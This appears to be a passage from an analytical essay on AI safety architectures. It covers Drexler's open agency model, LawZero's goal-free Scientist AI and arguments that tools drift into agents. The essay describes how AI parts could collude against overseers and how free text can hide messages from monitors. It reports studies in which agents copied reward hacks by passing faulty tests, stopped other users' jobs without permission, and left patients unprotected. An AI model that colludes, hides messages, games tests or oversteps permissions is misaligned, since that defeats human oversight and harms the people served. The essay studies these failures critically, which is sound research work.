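| Head of the laboratory | To approve, refuse or stop | The project file, which people can read | Controls the £20,000 |
| Ordering service, robot, instrument | To carry out the approved step | None; the results go into the project file | The £2,000 released for this trial |
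| Monitor | To report, and to freeze spending | Reads the project file | A fixed amount of computation |

The program in the earlier example got around a £200 limit by splitting an order in two. Here both halves would come out of the same £2,000 budget, so splitting an order would not allow more spending in total. It would still get around a rule that a manager must see every large purchase, unless a critic or the monitor has that rule in its instructions.

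Drexler thinks the old problem of an AI that resists correction hardly arises in such a system. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he notes that sensible plans always include plans for revising them. Revision corrects mistakes in a plan, but it does less to correct faults in the planning models, since the same models write the revision.

In Drexler's words, the design also "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles". One very capable model could therefore do every job in the table except the head's. This is the cheapest way to build an open agency, but the critics would then miss the same problems as the planners.

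### Short tasks and narrow messages

Several further measures limit what each part can do. The first makes every call a separate episode that begins with the same fixed model and ends when the model returns its answer. As Dai objected, this does not limit how far a plan reaches, but a call can carry unfinished work forward only through what it writes into the project file.

Some work needs lasting memory. The design system in Drexler's 2019 report stores its finished designs in a shared library so later projects can build on them. Such a library is safer than a model that keeps learning because people can audit it and delete entries, although nobody could read all of a large enough library.

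The messages between the parts can be limited too. The robot needs only quantities, a temperature and a time, and it returns a few numbers. A field that accepts one of eight temperatures carries three bits, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Free text leaves much more room, because if a writer can choose between two equally natural wordings at forty points in an explanation, those choices can encode any of 2^40, or about a trillion, messages.

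Peter Hroššo proposed banning models larger than the biggest of the time and building specialists of roughly human ability that talk to one another in ordinary English. Together the specialists might become superhuman, but people could read their messages and step in. Others replied that a model might not use words as people do, and that a cap on size might push developers to pack more concepts into each part of a network, making the models harder to understand. Hroššo answered that a hidden message must be much shorter than the text that carries it. He also thought that a specialist in computing might invent a secret code but would struggle to teach it to specialists in biology. This second argument depends on keeping the specialists' training narrow, but language models became capable through broad training.

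Using models of different origin should make their mistakes less alike. Some evidence suggests that even a small difference helps copies of one model share work. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups of one OpenAI model averaged 7.25 completed jobs when each agent received a different number in its prompt, 6.00 when they received no number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Different numbers also helped Google's Gemini, but a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. Giving copies different random numbers can stop them from all making the same choice, but it presumably doesn't supply knowledge they all lack.

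The last measure is Drexler's rule for advisers, which scores a plan as if the client will follow it, so that advisers aren't rewarded for persuasion. This rule is hard to keep in an open agency because the planners compete to be chosen. If a developer retrains them on which plans won, the training rewards persuasion. Drexler warned in 2019 that competition for customers would have the same effect on advisers, and that the most popular advice will often be harmful.

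### Would the parts collude?

These safeguards would be useless if the planners, critics and monitors colluded against the people they serve. Drexler argues that designers can choose conditions under which collusion fails, and he lists six.

| Collusion is easier if | It is harder if | In the laboratory's project |
|---|---|---|
| Few parts need to join | Many do | There are three planners and several critics |
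| Some of the parts are enough | A single defector can spoil it | Any critic can object directly to the head |
| The parts are alike | They have different histories and aims | The planners come from three developers, and the critics score points for finding faults |
| Any part can contact any other | Information passes through a few channels | Critics receive plans but cannot reply to the planners |
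| The parts meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision | Every call starts afresh |
| They all know these facts | They do not | Each prompt describes one task and not the whole system |

Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer the middle column, since competing proposals improve quality, independent critics catch errors, and fixed models give stable results. He concludes that a system can be trustworthy even if none of its parts is.

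Elementary game theory shows why memory matters. Suppose a planner and a critic can each cover for the other or expose it. If both cover, each scores 3. If only one exposes the other, it scores 5 and the other 0. If both expose, each scores 1. In a single round, exposing scores more whatever the other does. But if they remember each other and meet again with probability p, they can agree to cover until one of them breaks the agreement. Covering then pays if

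3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p),

which holds when p is at least one half. Without memory, they cannot enforce such an agreement.

Yudkowsky gave the standard objection in a discussion with Drexler. He said it is hubris to assume that people can arrange for twenty systems much smarter than themselves to defect when all twenty can do better by cooperating. The systems might predict one another's reasoning and cooperate without having met. Two copies of one model are an extreme case, since each could infer that the other will make the same choice. The only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, so both cover. Yudkowsky added that nobody can set a neural network's goals precisely enough to give two networks truly opposite goals. The developer chose the scores in the example, and a system might be pursuing something else.

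Drexler answered that his critics have to show that collusion would succeed in every possible design, while he needs only one in which it fails. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who dismisses the whole approach, but it is less help to a builder, who needs to know whether a particular design prevents collusion. Another participant, who found Drexler's case convincing, thought the approach required careful design and many parts, and expected two very capable systems left alone with each other to collude.

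More parts do not always help, however. Suppose that each of nine critics has a 30% chance of noticing a deceptive plan and reporting it. If they are independent, the plan gets past all nine 0.7^9 = 4% of the time. Now suppose that critics built from one model share a blind spot that covers 20% of such plans. The figure rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7^9 = 23%, and no number of extra critics can bring it below 20%. With three critics from each of three unrelated models, it is 11%. (All these rates are invented.)

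Adding parts can even make a system less safe if a deceptive plan needs only one of them to cooperate. If any of nine monitors can release a payment, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one does is 61%. The designer has to ensure that any part can stop an action and that starting one requires a large group to agree.

### Responsibility for the whole

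Models can also fail together without colluding. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested teams of language models on ordinary work. Each tested something that an open agency relies on, although none built the whole design, with rival planners and a person who chooses.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single Claude model with a team of nine copies of it. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and every missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at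 least $1,445 per patient. The researchers could therefore see which goal each system sacrificed.

In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The team's programs sacrificed more patients than the single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single model are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on a task, as are tests of the team on a different task.

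The researchers blame diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume somebody else will call for help. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Averaged across the models, the single agent led by 24 points, or by 4 after the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. The Claude model already knew how many cases each program had missed, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

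| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in points | Share of the gain that the three behaviours explain |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically clear) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One coder in charge of safety | 26 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |

The safety lead could edit any file, while the specification apparently worked by making each coder more cautious. Together they were the most reliable remedy on both tasks. Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This is evidence against relying on critics alone, though these critics were copies of the model they reviewed and were not rewarded for finding faults.

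These results show a tension in Drexler's proposal, which relies on each service doing only its own job. The coders in these teams stayed within their tasks, and patients would have died as a result. The best remedy made one part responsible for the whole and let it change anything in it, which is a step back towards a unitary agent. An open agency could instead make a person responsible, supported by a monitor that tests the finished product, but that person would have to understand the test.

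A related weakness appears when agents serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce. They compared one agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent, and usually ran each scenario 20 times. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The figures here are for Claude Opus 5.

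| What the users share | One agent for everybody | One agent each, able to send messages | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead with instructions to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled properly | 70.5% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
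| A group order or booking | Honours a user's special request about twice as often as the team | | Blocking the order until the agent has read its messages |

As groups of agents sharing a computing budget grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

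These agents had rival interests, as Drexler recommends for critics, but this didn't produce a good result for the group. Someone still had to decide whose task mattered most. In an open agency, the people who choose make that decision, so the study partly supports giving them a real choice. A lead agent with the right instructions could also set these priorities, and in groups of four and eight it outperformed the single agent that served everybody.

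### What passes between the parts

The group orders also show how a warning can fail. In 94% to 99% of team runs, the user's special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, reached the agent that placed the order. But only 47% to 67% of runs had the message in the model's input when it placed the order. A rule that told agents not to order too early helped somewhat, but a software check that refused the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 73% succeeded with the check and 46% without it. The monitor in the laboratory's project should be able to freeze spending, because a report can arrive after the money has been spent.

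More communication sometimes made teams perform worse. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams handled 81% of cases properly without messages and 69.5% with them. In the computing task, which had no shared notes, teams without messages achieved almost nothing. Drexler advises keeping channels few and well designed, which fits both results, but he gives no rule for deciding which channels a task needs.

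Bad behaviour can also spread from one part to another through messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them based on a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told the agent to report a task it could not complete, so any agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

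When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One sentence in the team's instructions, explaining that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, was enough to start the cheating. Among agents with nobody to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. The agents apparently treated acceptance as permission, despite the written rule against cheating.

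In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of 172 (34%) cheated anyway. So a reviewer can reject almost every cheat without stopping cheating from spreading. If the reviewer caught the copies as reliably as the originals, only about 0.2% of these agents would have had a cheat accepted. The danger is greater where the next check is weaker or missing.

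Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. In smaller teams, the timing of a warning also mattered. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after the warning, but when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% did.

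The agents weren't colluding, since they had no shared plan and hid nothing, but Drexler's conditions still help explain their behavior. Isolation helped prevent cheating, since agents seldom cheated unless they saw a cheat or learned that passing the tests was enough. Forgetting helped too. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is good evidence for starting a new conversation for each task, though it comes from one kind of programming problem.

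Using models from different developers would also have helped. The accepted cheat led every OpenAI model in the study and two small open models to cheat more, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team with such a model among its critics would have had an honest report every time. To do much good, the report would have to arrive before the cheat was accepted, and the other agents would have to be kept from seeing the rejected work.

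### Approving plans that nobody can judge

The remaining safeguard is the person who chooses. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep this role even under competition. He expects AI to take over fast decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but strategy allows more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. In an emergency, he writes, a leader could scan "a menu of presumably excellent options" and choose by instinct, though people may not accept even that delay. Choosing this way relies on the options already being good, but the person's approval was supposed to be one of the checks on whether they were.

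Let q be how much better a plan is than the average plan, and let e be the error in the person's judgement, so that the plan looks better by s = q + e. If q and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of a plan that looks better by s is

s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

If an expert judges the plans, and the variance of the expert's errors is a quarter of the variance in the plans' real quality, 80% of the best-looking plan's apparent advantage is real. If an outsider judges them with an error variance nine times that of real quality, only 10% of the advantage is real. Asking more planners for proposals therefore does little to help the outsider. The best-looking of thirty plans will look better than the best-looking of three, but nine tenths of the improvement will be error. If planners learn what impresses the outsider, even the remaining tenth may disappear.

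Critics are supposed to reduce the error, and Drexler would have AI systems explain each plan's costs, risks and consequences for people. This works when a critic can point to something the person can check, such as the fact that the compound is neither an acid nor a base. Many disputes can't be settled this way. A critic's objection may be as persuasive and as wrong as the plan, so the person needs a reply to the objection, and then an objection to the reply. If every statement gets three answers, the fifth round contains 243 answers.

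A written plan can also omit important information. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* argued that researchers should examine what happens inside the model as well as the plan it outputs. Drexler acknowledges that people may not always be able to interpret a plan, but points out that the services carrying it out must be able to, so it has to specify real actions. He also suggests rejecting plans with poor explanations. A person can see that a plan involves buying cyclodextrin, but it is harder to verify the purpose of the purchase or what the planner left unsaid. Soares's worry that one part would contain the whole alignment problem applies to the planners.

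Small steps are Drexler's best answer, because they replace one judgement about a plan with many checks on results. The head of the laboratory may know nothing about cyclodextrin but can still see that 31 milligrams dissolved at a cost of £1,700. If the result is disappointing, the loss is small. But each check covers only what somebody thought to measure, and it can catch only harm that appears before the next approval. A mixture that dissolves well but damages patients' kidneys a year later would pass every step in the project.

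In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that no single person understands everything about a spacecraft, yet people have reached the Moon. In those projects, each part had engineers who understood it and could refuse to approve it. In the laboratory's project, AI does every job except the head's. For the same protection, the laboratory would need to keep people who can repeat the critics' calculations and the monitor's measurements.

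## Can the central model be built without goals?

Dividing work among planners, critics and monitors helps less if one language model fills every role, because they all share any bad tendency in its weights. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes changing the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but would have no preference about what happens in the world. They attribute current models' unintended goals to training that imitates people or rewards results, and want to avoid both methods. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

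### Three ingredients of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to label photographs by matching the data has no preference between outcomes, but it acquires one if its developer gives some label twice the weight of another.

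They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances to pose the dangers they describe. A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it would only output probabilities. Removing one ingredient should be enough, but they restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails. They count even an aim that lasts for a single task as goal-directedness, so they are trying to exclude such aims as well as lasting goals. They can't remove all affordances, because people read the answers and act on them.

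### Answering by averaging over theories

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories, which are sets of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y. If D is the observed data, each theory T gets a weight

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D | T),

so a theory gains weight by being short and by making the data likely. The answer is the average of what the theories predict:

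P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

Suppose a solution of the chemist's compound has turned cloudy after a week, and the head of the laboratory asks whether the batch will still be usable in a month. (The theories are invented, and real ones would be much longer.)

| Theory | Length | Relative prior | Chance of cloudiness | Product | Weight | Chance that the batch lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
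| A: an impurity caused the cloudiness, and the compound is stable | 10 bits | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 50% | 95% |
| B: the compound reacts slowly with water | 11 bits | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 30% | 40% |
| C: it reacts with water, and the residue speeds up the reaction | 12 bits | 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 20% | 5% |

The answer is 0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 60.5%. A model that uses only the most likely theory would answer 95%. If the batch is worth £2,000 and a £300 test would reveal the problem in time, the 95% answer implies an expected loss of only £100 without the test, which makes the test look like a waste of money. The expected loss at 60.5% is £790, so the test is worth it.

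Suppose developers instead train an assistant on approval. The head has already promised the batch to a customer, and people in that position approve of "yes, it will keep" 80% of the time, of "about 60%" half the time, and of "no" 30% of the time, so the assistant will say yes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes such training as teaching a model to care about the consequences of its outputs. Accurate answers often win approval, so the assistant will often be right, but where readers can't check an answer, the training favours whatever they hope to hear. The predictor's estimate stays at 60.5% unless the data or the theories change.

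Most of the available data is text that people wrote, which may be false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's formal safety case, therefore proposes rewriting the training data. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society saying that the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes a record that the society said so in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible cause of the society's statement. A novel in which a robot begs for its life becomes evidence about what people write rather than an example for the predictor to follow.

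### Why the training should not produce goals

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to learn to generate them in proportion to their weights. Bengio and colleagues plan to use methods called generative flow networks. In a simple version, w(T) is the product in the table, q(T) is the probability that the network generates T, and Z is a total that the network also learns. Training reduces

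( log Z + log q(T) − log w(T) )²

for each theory it tries. This is zero for every theory only if q(T) = w(T)/Z, which here means Z = 2 and probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A method that maximised w would settle on theory A and ignore the others.

The process resembles reinforcement learning in that the network makes a series of choices and w acts as a score. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards actions for their consequences, but w depends only on the theory and a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens after the predictor answers can affect it. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues call training with such a score consequence-invariant. They also forbid developers to choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them.

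Two other features are meant to keep goals out. The predictor retains nothing between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. And each proper question has only one correct probability, which leaves no room for a hidden preference to affect the answer. But if a question's premise is impossible, the probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits the training objective and a hidden preference could determine which one the predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, along with very improbable ones that could lead to harm.

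These are good reasons to think the training doesn't reward goals, but they don't show that a network trained this way has no goals, which is harder to establish.

### Research, guarding and safety work

In scientific research, the predictor could help choose experiments. A useful experiment is expected to greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose the chemist purifies a sample and waits. It will turn cloudy again if B or C is true but not if A is, so the result divides the weights 50–50 and gives one bit of information. Adding residue to a fresh solution speeds up the reaction only if C is true, so that result divides the weights 80–20 and gives 0.72 bits. The chemist should therefore purify first. A separate network would learn from simulated results to propose informative experiments, and people would carry them out.

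Choosing an experiment is a kind of action, as Gwern argued about tools that choose what to observe. The most informative experiment might be dangerous, such as giving a new drug to a thousand people tomorrow. A system that seeks information might also tamper with the instruments that supply it. Bengio and colleagues would use the predictor as a guard to screen out dangerous experiments, and would describe each experiment as taking place in a world where the AI's own code is out of reach. The network that proposes experiments learns from simulated results, so real results never reward it. These measures seem adequate while people approve each experiment. But the whole cycle of experiment and revision still pursues knowledge, and it would look more like an agent if a laboratory automated the approvals.

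The predictor could also guard other AI systems. It would consider the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks the rule, and block the action if that chance is too high. For example, the laboratory requires the manager's approval for orders above £200. Suppose there is a 60% chance that this rule refers to single orders and a 40% chance that it refers to the whole purchase. Splitting a purchase into two £160 orders without approval would then have a 40% chance of breaking the rule, and a guard with a 5% limit would block it.

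Such a guard might have done better than the monitors that missed the Mythos 5 incident. Those monitors concluded from the model's written reasoning that its targets were simulated. A Scientist AI would treat that reasoning only as text the model had written, without assuming it was true. But the guard has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, or it may not foresee what an action will lead to. Someone would therefore have to keep it as capable as the best agents.

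The remaining use is AI safety research. An agent helping to design its successor might supply code with a hidden back door, but a predictor with no stake in the result would have no reason to. Bengio and colleagues want to ask the predictor, among other things, whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. They think people might need such an agent to defend themselves against a rogue one, so even their proposal for AI without agency allows that the world may eventually need agents.

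### The predictor in a loop with tools

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the result. The laboratory could, for example, replace the planner in its purchasing program with the predictor and have another model suggest possible steps.

| Next step | Chance that the compound arrives by Friday | Chance that the step breaks the purchasing rule |
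|---|---|---|
| Place two orders of £160 | 95% | 40% |
| Ask the manager to approve one order of £320 | 80% | 1% |
| Wait for the usual supplier | 2% | 0% |

The code splits the order if it picks the step with the best chance of success, but asks the manager if it first removes any step with more than a 5% chance of breaking the rule. The predictor gives the same unbiased figures in both cases, and its lack of goals prevents neither outcome. If a developer leaves out the last column, the resulting agent has an excellent model of the world but no check against breaking the rule.

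LawZero's design puts any agency the system needs into the scaffold, and the predictor checks each action. This improves on a model whose weights contain both the knowledge and a tendency to act recklessly, because people can read the rule that selects each step. The scaffold may even take suggestions from an untrusted agent. But the safety case covers only the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on top of it to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats the predictor as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls. Its example is an agentic scaffold that proposes to install a software patch.

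Checking steps one at a time can miss harm that accumulates. The guard in the safety case compares the log-odds of a harmful event if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. Suppose the event starts with a probability of 0.1%, and each of a hundred answers raises its log-odds by 0.05. One answer raises the probability to only 0.105%, and a guard that allows log-odds increases of up to 0.1 lets it through. If the increases add up, all hundred multiply the odds by e^5, or about 148, and the probability reaches 13%. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that the whole series stays within an acceptable limit, and they say developers must check or assume this separately for each use.

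### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose many laboratories buy a solvent from the same supplier, and the predictor publishes the probability that the solvent will run out this month. If the published figure is low, laboratories buy as usual and the true probability is 10%. If it is high, they stock up and the true probability rises to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate, so the predictor could greatly affect the chance of a shortage without making an error.

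In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence on the world. That question has one answer, here 10%, but in other cases the answer will be wrong once people read it. The safety case instead treats publication as an intervention. The predictor estimates what would follow from each figure that the system might publish, and a figure q is consistent if

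q = Q(Y | X, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" means that the system publishes q whatever else is true. The scaffold then chooses among the consistent figures by a written rule, for example by taking the one that leads to less harm. If there is no consistent figure, it publishes one that comes close.

This deals well with the fear of hidden steering, but there is still steering, because somebody has decided that a shortage is bad and put that decision into code. Few people would object in this case. An election forecast is a harder case, and the 2025 proposal would have a guard withhold the answer.

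In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues use a smaller example to show what consequence-invariance excludes. A number z moves one step left or right at a time. A predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any value it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the real probability. The predictor could therefore steer z towards a particular number and always be accurate. Let b(z) be the published probability minus one half. Steering z up to +10 from anywhere below it requires b to be positive at both −5 and +5. But swapping left and right leaves the set-up unchanged, and a consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror images alike, so b(−z) = −b(z). If b is positive at +5, it must be negative at −5, so the predictor cannot steer z to +10 from everywhere below it.

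A predictor that always pushes the number towards zero passes this test, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, and the safety case includes no analysis of this. A half-trained predictor will also make lopsided errors, so the requirement applies to the training process rather than to every predictor it produces.

Commercial pressure could bring back the feedback that the training leaves out. If a company retrains its predictor every few months and drops the versions that customers dislike, it is selecting predictors by their consequences, even if no individual training run does.

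### Agents hidden inside the predictor

A predictor has to understand liars and schemers to forecast what they will do. Some of its theories might also contain a hidden agenda, explaining the data well but giving misleading answers to certain questions. The preference for short theories makes this less likely. A version of theory A with ten extra bits of secret instructions would start with 1/1,024 of A's weight. If it explained the cloudiness equally well, it would have about 0.05% of the total weight, so it could shift the averaged answer by at most about 0.05 percentage points. An agenda elaborate enough to be dangerous would need many more bits. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. This argument depends on a scheming theory being longer than its honest rivals, and Bengio and colleagues still call for more research on the threat.

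An agent might also form in the network that approximates the theories, where the length of a theory offers less protection. The safety case addresses this with a theorem:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, one sorts randomly initialised predictors into groups with nearly equal training error. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion. (Both numbers are invented.)

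The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

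The figure is offered only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But I think whether R is small depends mainly on whether the errors are independent. If 1% of predictors have a general tendency to underrate psychological harm, that one fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be close to 1%. Nine critics with a shared blind spot would likewise fail together. According to the safety case itself, dangerous predictors would be less rare if their errors lay where training hardly penalises them. Developers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search could not prove the claim even if it found none.

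### The cost of accurate inference

If a question leaves fifty yes-or-no facts open, there are more than a thousand trillion combinations to average over, so the inference machine has to learn good approximations in training. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although playing well takes a large network. That network can practise on as many games as the rules can generate. A compact world model could likewise supply unlimited practice questions, and more computation would bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues hope this would make the system safer as it grew, whereas they see current models becoming more prone to deception.

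However, people gave the Go programs the rules of the game, while a Scientist AI would have to learn its own world model. Bengio and his co-authors accept that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to do that.

An undiscovered theory can also distort the answer without raising the training error. Suppose training never tries theory C. The network can then reach zero error by generating A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, and its answer about the batch rises from 60.5% to 74%. Bengio and colleagues would supply the system with theories that human scientists have already proposed, put error margins around its probabilities, and make the guard more cautious where the margins are wide. These measures help with known theories and rough estimates, but less with a danger that nobody has described, because margins based on the theories a system has found may not allow for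 one it has missed.

### What exists in late 2026

LawZero has published a design, a safety argument that depends on unproved assumptions, and an experiment on existing language models. Neither the safety case nor any of the three papers featured on LawZero's *Research* page reports a trained Scientist AI. In the experiment, researchers blanked out or added noise to part of the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use similar blanking in training, so a model might be able to notice when it is being trained. This result concerns ordinary language models and does not test LawZero's design.

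The safety case in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve, but it gives no finished algorithm for doing so and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. It also excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. The paper acknowledges these limits. It claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off, but this holds at most for the predictor, not for what people do with it.

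Researchers have used generative flow networks to produce and weigh causal theories. As of the 2025 proposal, they had done so only in particular domains and with networks much smaller than those of leading models. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core components at scale.

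Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that training a system to be honest only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed. These are large changes, because the safety case rules out starting from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train a very capable predictor from scratch. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing language model into a guard that estimates risks and gives short explanations. It could be ready much sooner, but its weights would come from a model that learned by imitating people, so the main argument that the system lacks goals would not apply to it.

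## Would developers and users keep to systems without agency?

Even if the central model has no goals, as with LawZero's predictor, people would have to keep choosing not to build agents around it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that they won't, because agents are worth more to their users than tools are.

### The cost of a person in the loop

Gwern expects customers to prefer an agent to a tool unless the agent is considerably worse, because they want results more than advice. Someone who looks up directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving. An investor wants money, and even excellent advice to buy an underpriced share is of little use if the price will rise within microseconds, before a person can act.

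Human review also takes time. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 0.09 hours, but the whole job still takes 1.09 hours, only about nine times faster than before. Review now takes up 92% of the time, and dropping it would make the job about twelve times faster again.

| Speed of the machine | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping the review |
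|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 0.009 hours | 112 times |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the person takes a share h of the original time and the machine becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

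1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. With one hour of review in ten, the limit is ten. Every improvement in the machine therefore makes the reviewer more expensive to keep.

The limit applies to how quickly one job can finish. Ten reviewers can check ten jobs at once, so a company can still increase its output by paying more reviewers. Review also adds relatively little delay when another step is slow. Claude's protein campaigns took 24 to 48 hours of computing, so an hour of human review at the end would have added 2% to 4%, and much less once the laboratory work is counted. I expect companies to keep human reviewers for much longer in drug research than in share trading.

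Gwern's examples come mostly from fast fields. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast, so profitable trading firms involve few people in these decisions. When a program goes wrong, as one did at Knight Capital, it is hard to find the fault before losses mount. The US Air Force relied so heavily on drones that it struggled to recruit enough people to oversee them.

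People can also stop being useful as reviewers. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Players later left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern makes a similar point about pilots, whose errors now cause most airline accidents, but this evidence is weaker because accident records don't include the crashes that pilots prevented.

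Mitchell and colleagues give a contrasting example. In 1980, American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, but people checked the warning against other warning systems and found it was false. These reviewers had independent evidence, which the chess players lacked, and a mistake would have done far more harm than the delay.

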